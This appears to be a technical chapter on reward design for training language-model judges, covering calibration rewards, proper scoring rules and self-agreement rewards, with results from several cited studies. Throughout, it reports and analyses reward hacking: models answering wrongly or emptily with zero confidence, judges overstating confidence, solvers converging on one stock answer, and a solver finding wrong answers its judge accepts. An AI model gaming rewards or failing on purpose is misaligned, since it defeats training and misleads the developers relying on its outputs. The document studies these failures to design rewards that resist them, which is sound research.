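If a decisiveness bonus teaches a judge to overstate its confidence, developers might reward it for calibration instead. But a judge can be well calibrated without reliably picking the better answer. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer and reports a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated if the first answer is better in half of the pairs.

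A judge can also be perfectly calibrated by giving verdicts it knows are wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports this behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs. After further training with the negative Brier score as the only reward, the model's accuracy fell from 63.0 per cent to zero, because it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which earns the highest possible reward.

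### Calibration measures that don't reward honesty

Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort verdicts into groups by stated confidence, often ten of them, and calculate

ECE = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

The judge in the earlier example has a belief of 0.6 on half of its pairs and 0.9 on the other half. Its ECE is zero whether it reports these beliefs or reports 0.75 on every pair. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, only the honest reports get the best expected score.

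A model can even get a low ECE by accident. Damani and colleagues trained one model only on correctness, and it reported 85 to 100 per cent confidence on nearly every question in every dataset. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it was right about 90 per cent of the time there.

ECE becomes worse as a reward when the groups are small. In a group with a single verdict, it is just the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. On average this difference is

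p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c,

which falls as c rises whenever p is above 0.5. With a belief of 0.6, an honest report costs 0.48 and a report of 1 costs 0.40. With a belief below 0.5, the best report is 0. An absolute-difference penalty therefore pushes every report to one extreme or the other.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) nevertheless suggests this penalty as a way to discourage inflated confidence. It correctly argues that the reward is highest when confidence matches the outcome, but a model has to choose its confidence before it knows the outcome. It therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting full confidence in the likelier outcome.

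Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, point out that a related reward, which compares confidence with a smoothed measure of accuracy, isn't a proper scoring rule either. Averaging accuracy over several samples would help a judge only if its verdicts varied. When every sample gives the same answer, as usually happened with the Indian-language judge, the average is either 0 or 1, and the judge still has an incentive to exaggerate its confidence.

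### Correctness minus the Brier score

Damani and colleagues solve the problem of deliberate errors by rewarding correctness and calibration together. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

reward = outcome − (c − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With belief p and stated confidence c, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)².

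The second term is zero only when c = p, so for any given answer the model earns the most by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns p², which rises with p, so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, which is less than the model would earn from any answer with some chance of being right and an accurate confidence.

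The proof also covers other proper scoring rules. Let S(p, 1) be the penalty for a right answer given with confidence p, S(p, 0) the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the reward for correctness. The model has no incentive to prefer an answer that is less likely to be right as long as S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) never exceeds λ. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed λ is large enough for every p.

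In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, two thirds of which were missing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The right-hand columns of the table show averages over six datasets that the model hadn't trained on.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
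|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. But a model with an accuracy of 62.1 per cent could get a Brier score of 0.235 by reporting a confidence of 0.621 every time. So most of the improvement in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 came from ending the overconfidence, and only a little from telling right answers apart from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, RLCR's confidence ranks them correctly about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the model trained only on correctness.

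On mathematics, RLCR reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.26 to 0.10 with nearly the same accuracy. A separate confidence model matched RLCR's ECE and ranked answers better, at 78 per cent compared with 67. But it requires training and running a second large model.

Damani and colleagues also tried applying the calibration-only reward to just the tokens in which the model analysed its uncertainty and stated its confidence, so that the reward could not directly reinforce bad answers. This prevented deliberate errors. Accuracy held at 62.0 per cent, and ECE was 0.08. But the model learned little about which answers to trust. It ranked right answers above wrong ones only 53 per cent of the time, and its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than it would have got by reporting the same confidence for every answer.

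### When being wrong on purpose pays

Tan and colleagues generalise RLCR by letting the reward for correctness depend on confidence. A right answer earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c), so the expected reward is p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c). They call a scheme non-hackable if honest confidence always maximises this reward, and if an honest model's expected reward never falls as its chance of being right increases. They prove that a smooth scheme meets both requirements exactly when

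f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c = h(c), with h(c) ≤ 0 for every c, and f(0) ≥ g(0).

Here f′ and g′ are the slopes of the two rewards, and f(0) and g(0) are their limits as confidence approaches 0. The equality makes the slope of the expected reward zero at c = p, and the sign of h makes that point a maximum. (If h is strictly negative, c = p is the only best report.) The last condition ensures that extra skill never reduces the reward. As an honest model's belief increases, its expected reward changes at the rate f(c) − g(c). This gap is smallest at zero confidence, because f rises and g falls as confidence grows. So if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence, it does at every other confidence level too.

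RLCR passes, with h = −2 and f(0) = g(0) = 0. Rewarding correctness alone passes only weakly, because h is zero and misreporting confidence doesn't lower the model's reward. Tan and colleagues also show that every non-hackable scheme is equivalent, apart from constants added to the rewards, to averaging the kind of abstention penalties Kalai and colleagues use.

Doubling the Brier penalty breaks the last condition. An honest model then earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model does better by giving up on every question it has less than an even chance of answering correctly. Adding the log score to correctness gives an honest model

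p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative when p is below about 0.648.

A model could also fail deliberately on only some attempts. With the doubled penalty, a model that believes it has a 0.2 chance of being right earns −0.12 on average for an honest attempt. If it writes gibberish half of the time and always reports 0.1, it is right 10 per cent of the time and earns −0.08 on average. Its reports are still calibrated, so a developer who checked only calibration would not notice the problem.

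### What the models did in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several of these rewards, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. BigMath and DeepMath contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA-Modified removes two sources at random, which makes a question harder if the missing sources are relevant. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
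|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness plus log score | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Correctness plus a small log score | 31.4 | 53.3 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 65.4 |
| RLCR | 31.2 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 65.0 |

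Both calibration-only rewards drove accuracy to almost exactly zero everywhere. On HotpotQA-Modified, the doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy by a relative 16 per cent on easy questions and 54 per cent on hard ones. Correctness plus the log score reduced it by 68 and 90 per cent. The larger drops on hard questions fit the theory, since the model should give up first on questions it expects to get wrong. By the last step of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

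The thresholds don't predict every result. On DeepMath, both hackable rewards drove accuracy to zero even on easy problems, although the model trained on correctness alone solved 53 per cent of them, just above the threshold for the doubled Brier penalty. This is probably because what matters is the model's estimated chance of success early in training, when it is weaker. Once it stops attempting a problem, it gets no practice at solving it.

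The small log score shows how to use the logarithm safely. Tan and colleagues gave it a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, and had the model choose from 101 confidence levels, the lowest of which counted as 1/202. Keeping confidence above 0 limits the log penalty, and the low weight keeps it from outweighing correctness. Even at the lowest level, a right answer earns 1 + ln(1/202)/ln 202 = 0, slightly more than a wrong one. The model showed no sign of hacking this reward.

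Damani and colleagues also tested the log score at full weight. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and predicted the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. Under correctness plus the log score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and its accuracy fell to zero. Under RLCR, it was right 34.4 per cent of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the log version reached 59.5 per cent accuracy and showed no sign of this behaviour. Training may not lead a model to fail on purpose even when the reward favours it, especially when the model can answer many of the questions.

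A non-hackable reward does not guarantee good accuracy either. Tan's experiments also tested the Brier-log hybrid, which gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It meets every condition, but its accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 33.1 per cent, compared with 53.1 per cent for a reward based on correctness alone. One possible reason is that the hybrid gives little reward for modest success. An honest model that is right 40 per cent of the time receives about 0.09, compared with 0.16 under RLCR and 0.40 under correctness alone.

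The hybrid penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If a model's belief is 0.6, reporting 0.8 lowers its expected reward by 0.077 and reporting 0.4 lowers it by 0.038, whereas under RLCR both lower it by 0.04. Tan and colleagues arrange such schemes on a spectrum and found that models trained with them mostly showed the expected differences in confidence. A developer could use this asymmetry to offset a model's known tendency to overstate its confidence.

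### A margin between right and wrong answers

Another experiment casts doubt on RLCR itself. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, trained models that answer questions with the help of a search engine. Under RLCR, a right answer with a confidence of 0 earns the same as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, and they suspected that this overlap would make training unstable. They compared it with a version that gives the Brier score a weight of one third, and with a margin-separated reward:

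right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²); wrong answer: −β₂c².

A right answer now receives a reward of at least 1, and a wrong one at most 0. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with expected calibration error (ECE) in brackets.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% (0.528) | 61.1% (0.363) | 45.7% (0.452) |
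| RLCR | 22.3% (0.091) | 65.2% (0.221) | 28.5% (0.115) |
| One third of the Brier score | 44.5% (0.307) | 67.7% (0.281) | 44.2% (0.274) |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% (0.303) | 69.3% (0.238) | 45.5% (0.272) |

RLCR nearly halved the smallest model's accuracy, which Xuan and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. This drop conflicts with the findings of Damani's and Tan's teams that RLCR roughly preserved accuracy. It also seems to conflict with the proof that an honest attempt always earns more reward than giving up.

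The proof's protection can fail while a model is still overconfident. Under RLCR, an attempt with stated confidence c and probability p of being right earns c(2p − c) on average, so it beats giving up, which earns 0, only if c is less than 2p. Before this training, the 3-billion-parameter model was right on 34 per cent of these questions and reported a confidence of about 0.9 even when it was wrong. If it reports 0.9 on everything, an attempt earns −0.20 on average. It could gain more by learning to report 0.34, but giving up may be easier to learn. With one third of the Brier score, an attempt at 0.9 confidence earns +0.16, and with the margin-separated reward it earns +0.14 if both weights are 1.

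This would explain why only RLCR damaged accuracy, and why the 7-billion-parameter model, which answers most of these questions correctly, was unaffected on them. But Damani's model also started with low accuracy and high confidence, and it didn't give up. The two setups differ in several other ways, including the use of a search tool. Damani's and Tan's teams also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division can favour an option that scores higher more often over one that scores higher by a larger margin. For example, a model that is right a third of the time scores below 0 on two attempts out of three, while giving up guarantees a 0.

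RLCR's low ECE in the table comes partly from the failures themselves, because wrong answers with a confidence of 0 are perfectly calibrated. The margin-separated reward preserved accuracy but left the smallest model with an ECE of 0.303. That model's Brier score was also 0.303, and under RLCR both figures were 0.091. The two measures coincide when nearly every reported confidence is 0 or 1, so the model had probably learned to rate most answers as either certainly right or certainly wrong.

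The margin-separated reward differs less from a weighted Brier score than its formula suggests. If both weights equal β, it is exactly (1 + β) times the reward

outcome − λ(c − outcome)², with λ = β/(1 + β).

With β = 0.5, for instance, it is 1.5 times the reward with one third of the Brier score, and that factor doesn't change which behaviour is best. If the weights β₁ and β₂ differ, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. The best report becomes pβ₁/(pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂), so if β₁ is twice β₂, the best report for a belief of 0.6 is 0.75. Equal weights keep the margin and don't reward this exaggeration.

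### What carries over to judges

These experiments trained models to answer questions, where almost any string of text would be a wrong answer. A pairwise judge has fewer ways to fail because it chooses between only two answers, so it always assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to the verdict it considers more likely to be correct. The table shows the average reward an honest judge receives for giving that verdict.

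| Belief in the better verdict | RLCR | Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A judge earns 0 in every column if it gives an output that is sure to be marked wrong and states a confidence of 0. A two-way judge therefore has no reason to err on purpose under the doubled Brier penalty, even though that penalty did so much damage on hard questions. Under correctness plus the log score, it does have a reason at a belief of 0.6, provided it can produce an output that is sure to be marked wrong. It might declare a tie when no label is a tie, or write a verdict that the grading program can't read but still scores as wrong.

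Without such an output, even the log version is safe. The two verdicts are equally uncertain, so their calibration terms are equal, and the better verdict earns 2p − 1 more for correctness. A reward for calibration alone has no correctness term, so the judge would earn the same for choosing the first answer with a confidence of 0.7 as for choosing the second with a confidence of 0.3. A developer could recover the better verdict by reversing every verdict with a confidence below 0.5, but the raw verdicts would mislead anyone who used them.

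The two-way choice also prevents the failure that may have affected Xuan's models. Since p is at least 0.5, 2p is at least 1, so the judge's stated confidence can't exceed 2p. Even an overconfident judge therefore does at least as well under RLCR by choosing the better verdict as by giving up. This assumes it can identify the better verdict. If a misleading cue makes its verdicts right only 40 per cent of the time on some pairs and it reports 0.9, it averages −0.09 on those pairs and would earn more by giving up with an invalid verdict.

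Developers can close this loophole by making invalid outputs the worst option. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judges to state the probability of a preference and rewards them with 1 minus the squared error. An output without a readable probability earns 0, the same as a wrong prediction made with certainty. The judge also can't switch to an easier prediction, because it doesn't choose a verdict and only reports the probability of an event it can't influence, such as the first answer being preferred. A calibration reward is then reasonable on its own, because the lowest expected penalty, p(1 − p) for an event with probability p, shrinks as the judge gets better at telling the answers apart.

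Other judging tasks lack this protection. Suppose the labels include ties, and the judge assigns probability 0.55 to the first answer, 0.44 to the second and 0.01 to a tie. Under correctness plus the log score, the expected reward is −0.14 for choosing the first answer and −0.05 for declaring a tie with a confidence of 0.01. The judge would declare a tie because it is almost certain that this verdict is wrong. Under RLCR, the expected reward is 0.30 for choosing the first answer and almost zero for declaring a tie.

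Pointwise judges face much the same problem as Tan's models if the reward requires an exact match with a labelled score from 1 to 10. A careful judge might have only a 0.3 chance of matching, and it can easily miss on purpose by giving an excellent answer a 1. The honest attempt earns 0.09 under RLCR, −0.12 with the doubled Brier penalty and −0.31 with the log score. For such a judge, a smaller weight on the Brier score than RLCR uses would be safer, because an honest attempt can then still earn more than a deliberate miss while the judge is overconfident.

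A calibration reward can also reduce the harm done by position bias. When a judge can't assess a pair and reports a confidence of 0.5, RLCR gives it an average reward of 0.25 for either verdict, so picking the first answer out of habit doesn't lower its reward. Reporting a confidence above 0.5 does, and a developer can then use the reported confidence to see which verdicts are guesses.

If developers still want a decisiveness bonus, the choice of scoring rule affects how much damage it does. With the Brier score, a bonus of L(2c − 1) pushes several high beliefs to the same report of 1. With the Brier-log hybrid, the best report satisfies

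1 − c = (1 − p)/(1 + 2L).

With L = 0.2, the judge reports 0.71 when its belief is 0.6 and 0.93 when its belief is 0.9. These reports are still exaggerated, but different beliefs lead to different reports, so later recalibration can recover the beliefs.

### Wrong and biased labels

A scoring rule trains a judge to report its chance of matching the label, which can differ from its chance of being right. Suppose 10 per cent of the labels in a two-way task are wrong at random. A judge that is right 90 per cent of the time matches the label 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time, so it scores best by reporting 0.82. This makes it look less reliable than it is, but it should still choose the better answer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own experiments, grading errors can distort confidence.

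Biased labels do more harm, because they also change the verdict. Suppose the longer answer wins 65 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, but only because annotators favour length. On a pair whose contents give the shorter answer a 0.6 probability of being better, a judge trained with RLCR maximises its expected reward by choosing the longer one and reporting 0.55 confidence. Yet that answer has only a 0.4 probability of being better. The judge would still appear perfectly calibrated on data with the same labelling bias.

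Calibration can also fail when the data changes. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA but averaged 0.21 on the six datasets it was not trained on. The data also changes for a judge that provides rewards, because the model it trains keeps producing different answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* therefore calls for a judge that stays calibrated as that model changes, not just on a fixed test set.

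## What happens when the judge's own verdicts supply the reward?

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the judge can't influence the outcome it predicts, and in self-rewarded training it can. Suppose that on a given pair, a judge says "first" with probability q, reports q as its confidence in "first", and receives as its reward the negative Brier score measured against another of its own verdicts. The expected penalty is q(1 − q), which is 0.24 when q is 0.6 and zero when q is 0 or 1. The judge can eliminate the penalty by always giving the same verdict on that pair, whether or not it is right.

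Researchers have mostly tested rewards based on a model's own outputs on solvers (models that answer questions) and seldom on judges. The incentive is the same for both, but a vote corrects a solver's mistakes more easily than a judge's.

### Agreement as a bonus for decisiveness

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) divides the rewards a model can compute from its own outputs into two families. Ensemble-based rewards compare several samples, as majority voting does. Certainty-based rewards use the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. Some of these favour low entropy, where the model concentrates its probability on few options. Others favour outputs with a high overall probability, or a wide gap in probability between the two most likely options.

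For a judge with two possible verdicts, these rewards are nearly the same thing. If it says "first" with probability q, two samples agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)² = ½ + ½(2c − 1)²,

where c is the probability of its likelier verdict. The gap between the two verdicts is 2c − 1, which is the earlier decisiveness bonus with the sampling probability in place of stated confidence.

| Probability of the likelier verdict | Chance that two samples agree | Gap | Entropy |
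|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 |

Agreement and the gap rise steadily with c, and entropy falls. None of them depends on which answer is better.

Certainty-based rewards create more shortcuts when they cover the judge's written reasoning as well as its verdict. If the reward is for low average entropy, the judge can raise it by adding predictable filler. Adding 100 tokens of filler to 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 lowers the average to about 0.25. If the reward is for the probability of the whole output, the judge can raise it by skipping the reasoning, because shorter outputs tend to be more probable. When every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token output has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token output about 0.00003.

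### What certainty does to accuracy

In a hypothetical example, a judge compares 100 pairs of answers. It is right 70 per cent of the time on each of 60 pairs and 40 per cent of the time on each of the other 40, so its accuracy is 0.58. Its majority verdict is right on the first group and wrong on the second, so its verdicts match the majority 70 per cent of the time on the first group and 60 per cent of the time on the second. Average agreement with the majority is therefore 0.66.

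If training makes the judge always give its original majority verdict, agreement rises from 0.66 to 1.00, but accuracy rises only from 0.58 to 0.60. The judge is now wrong every time on the 40 cases where its majority was mistaken. If a developer treats the share of samples behind the majority as the judge's confidence, the Brier score rises from 0.198 to 0.40, so calibration gets much worse.

The result depends on how the judge's mistakes are spread over the pairs. After full sharpening, the judge's accuracy equals the share of pairs on which its majority verdict was right at the start.

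| How often the judge is right before training | Accuracy before | Agreement before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% on every pair | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 70% on 60 pairs, 40% on 40 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 90% on 50 pairs, 45% on 50 | 0.675 | 0.725 | 0.50 |

The third judge starts with the highest accuracy and ends with the lowest, because its majority is narrowly wrong on half of the pairs.

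A judge can also reach perfect agreement without reading the answers, by always choosing the first one. Like J1's stricter reward, a reward for choosing the same answer in both orders would rule out this habit but not a preference for the longer answer. It would also reward a judge that always declares a tie, if ties are allowed. A pointwise judge can reach perfect agreement by scoring every answer 7.

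He et al. argue that every reward in both families sharpens the model's initial preferences. This helps when the model's initial confidence correlates with correctness and hurts when it doesn't. In their experiments with solvers, performance rose and then collapsed under every such method, and only the timing of the collapse differed.

### Solvers that learned to agree with themselves

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the solver Qwen2.5-Math-7B to match the majority among 32 of its own answers to each problem. They trained it separately on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems that were not in those sets. Its accuracy peaked at about double its level before this training. For two of the three training sets, this peak matched the peak from training with the correct answers.

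The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Test accuracy on this set peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the final level reached by training with correct answers. It then collapsed, just as the reward for agreement jumped. By then the solver was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the problem, much like a judge that always says "first". Accuracy also collapsed on the easier MATH set when training went beyond two passes through the data.

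Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, found responses that gave a stock answer even though the reasoning was often correct. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 500 mathematics problems, had it write more of the same kind, and rewarded answers that matched the majority of its samples. Their method discards problems on which the samples agree too little or too much. With this filter, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 47.6 to 52.6 per cent over three rounds.

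Without the filter, the average reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply after about 100 steps and ended at 11.6 per cent. On ASDiv, a set of elementary word problems, accuracy ended at 1.5 per cent without the filter and 89.0 per cent with it. The solver often worked through a problem correctly and then gave 0 as the final answer. A reward for agreement among verdicts ignores the reasoning, so a judge could likewise write a sound comparison that favours the second answer and then choose the first.

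### Models that grade their own answers

A model can also grade each of its answers separately. Fang and colleagues tried this for comparison, using Yuan and colleagues' method with a grading prompt adapted to mathematics. Over three rounds, the Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.6 to 32.7 per cent, while that of the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 74.2 to 71.6 per cent. For both models, rewards from majority votes tracked the true rewards more closely than the models' own grades. The self-grading runs also used a different training algorithm, DPO, so the grades may not account for the whole decline.

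Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) got self-grading to work in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, but only with the right prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A frozen copy of the same model received only the final expression and labeled it correct or incorrect. A program also checked the expressions, but its results didn't affect the reward.

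The experiment compared four grading prompts. Early on, the judge rejected nearly all wrong expressions under every prompt. Under the three less explicit prompts, the solver later found wrong expressions that the judge accepted, and the judge's reward rose above the program's. Under the most explicit prompt, the two rewards stayed close, and the solver improved by about 20 per cent, as much as it did with the program as judge. Only the solver hacked the reward, because the judge never changed. The experiment therefore shows how exploitable a model's verdicts can be, but it did not test what a judge learns from its own verdicts.

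Simonds and colleagues had refined the judge's prompt to reduce the number of wrong expressions it accepted. They could do this because a program can identify wrong expressions in Countdown. A developer who needs a judge for essays has no such program to test prompts against.

The solver improved on simple integration problems even though the judge wrongly accepted about 10 per cent of answers and wrongly rejected about 10 per cent. In another run, the solver trained on problems it had written and reached 43 per cent on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a university calculus contest. Simonds and colleagues count this as an 8 per cent improvement, and they suspect that the frozen judge caused the plateau that followed.

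### A judge trained on its own earlier scores

In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write factual questions, answer them with a search tool, and judge the answers. Training rotates through the three roles. The question writer gets a higher reward when the judge gives mixed scores to several attempts at a question, since mixed scores suggest a useful level of difficulty. The judge gets a reward when its verdict matches a stored reference score.

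When Sun and colleagues describe the training steps, they say these reference scores are verdicts that the judge itself gave earlier in the same round. But they also say that rule-based verification grounds the judge's reward, so it isn't entirely clear how much outside information the scores contain.

With an untrained judge, the question writer had learned by the third cycle to produce questions that were far too hard or had no answer. The judge's scores on these were close to random, which gave the question writer a high reward, and the solver stopped improving. Training the judge greatly reduced this hacking, and the solver kept improving for longer. The judge also got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini.

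This is the most favourable result for training a judge on its own verdicts, but sharpening alone could explain part of it. If a judge accepts half of the attempts at an unanswerable question, the entropy of its scores is 0.69, the highest possible. If it learns to repeat its usual verdict and rejects 95 per cent of them, the entropy falls to 0.20. The question writer then gains little from unanswerable questions, even if the judge has become no better at assessing answers to ordinary questions.

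The rise in the judge's measured accuracy suggests that it improved in other ways too. Since all three roles share the same parameters, it may have become a better judge by learning to search for and answer questions. Sun's team didn't separate this effect from the effect of the judge's own reward. In an earlier test, they found that a judge sharing its parameters with the solver gave more useful rewards than a frozen one.

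Progress eventually levelled off even with a trained judge. In the third round, Sun and colleagues added real verification data, equal in size to 1 per cent of an existing search model's training set. The solver then did better than it did with a judge trained only on data the system had generated.

### When a vote was as good as an answer key

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, report the strongest evidence for self-agreement. They trained two solvers, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

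In one version, Yue and Vance used the solver's own vote to decide which answers to reward. Before training, they sampled 32 of the solver's answers to each question. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the label. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Across six combinations of solver and question set, solvers trained this way scored 0.2 points lower out of 100 on new questions than those trained with the answer key (95 per cent interval, 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher). None of the 18 runs collapsed.

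The answer key was a weak baseline on NQ-open, one of the three question sets, because it rejected more than a third of the answers that a separate audit accepted. In four of six runs on that set with one solver, the solver ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. On the other two sets, the vote averaged about 1.2 points below the key. A much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 2.0 points higher than the vote over all six combinations.

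The design differs from ordinary majority voting in ways that favour stability. The labels came from the untrained solver and never changed, training lasted only 120 steps, and a penalty kept the solver close to its starting point. The solver could also earn reward by abstaining, so training taught it to abstain when its samples disagreed instead of favouring every narrow majority answer more strongly.

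The threshold of 20 votes failed in one combination, where the solver's answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. The vote therefore rewarded many answers that were more likely wrong than right, and the solver scored 3.4 points lower than the one trained with the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 closed the gap. Yue and Vance conclude that developers need a labelled sample to set the threshold.

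A judge could learn in the same way to abstain when its own votes are split. With 32 samples per pair, the judge in the worked example would cast about 22 votes for its majority on each of the first 60 pairs and about 19 on each of the other 40. A threshold of 21 would remove many of the mistaken majorities, along with some of the correct ones. It would not remove errors from a bias so strong that the judge gives the same wrong verdict 30 times out of 32.

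### What separates gains from collapse

Starting accuracy matters mainly through the share of questions on which the majority answer is right. He et al. found that the timing of a solver's collapse depended more on its initial abilities than on engineering choices. Very small training sets were an exception and didn't lead to collapse even when every initial majority answer was wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues observed the same stability when they trained on the 30 problems of a single competition. The solver's samples for each problem soon all gave the same answer, so training had nothing left to reinforce. A large dataset keeps supplying new problems on which the samples disagree, and giving the same answer to every problem eventually becomes the easiest way to make them agree.

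Stopping training early prevents the collapse if researchers can tell when it is approaching. They can't tell from the reward, because it rises as accuracy falls. In Shafayat's experiments, a labelled sample of 1 per cent of DAPO was enough to find a stopping point close to the best one for every test set.

They also tried training with fixed majority labels from the untrained model. Training became stable, and the solver did about as well as with continually updated labels. Fixed labels remove the reward for a constant answer, because a judge that always outputs "first" matches only about half of them if the original majorities are evenly divided between first and second. The mistakes in the original labels remain.

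Difficulty filtering removes the hard problems, where the solver's answers are least likely to be correct when they agree. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of the DAPO dataset, the solver kept improving over three passes through the data and did about as well as one trained with correct answers on the full set. Choosing the easiest problems by the share of answers that matched the majority, which needs no labels, worked as well as choosing them by the true success rate.

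This filter should be less useful for judges. A solver that guesses at a hard problem gives many different answers, so its largest group is small. A judge has only two verdicts, so if it guesses at random 16 times, the more common verdict gets about 60 per cent of the votes on average, which looks like a weak preference. And if the judge falls back on a habit such as choosing the first answer, its samples agree strongly on the pairs it can't assess, so a filter based on agreement would keep them.

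In all of these experiments, developers had some information from outside the model, even when none of it entered the reward directly.

| Experiment | Model trained | Source of the reward | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Solver | Majority of its current or original answers | Labelled sample to decide when to stop |
| Fang and colleagues | Solver | Majority of its current answers | 500 existing problems |
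| Simonds and colleagues | Solver | Frozen copy of the model as judge | Program that exposed bad prompts |
| Yue and Vance | Solver | Majority of its original answers | Labelled sample to check the threshold |
| Sun and colleagues | Question writer, solver and judge | The judge's scores, and their variation | Search tool; 1 per cent real verification data late in training |

### Scattered and shared mistakes

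The worked example treats each pair separately, so a wrong majority can only become more certain. Real training updates one set of parameters on many problems at once, so what a model learns from one can correct its answer to another. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested this with a solver, Qwen3-4B-Base. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as they would expect from resampling alone.

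Their explanation is that wrong labels do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions. Suppose a batch has 60 correct labels and 40 wrong ones, and each pushes with a strength of 1. The correct labels all push the same way, so their pushes add up to 60. If the wrong labels push in random directions, their pushes mostly cancel and add up to only about √40, or 6.3. If the wrong labels all push the same way, their pushes add up to 40.

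Random errors are a simple case. If a label of 1 or 0 flips with probability ε, the expected reward for an output whose true reward is r becomes

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant ε and leaves the original signal multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30 per cent of labels flipped (ε = 0.3), the expected update is 40 per cent as large but points in the same direction.

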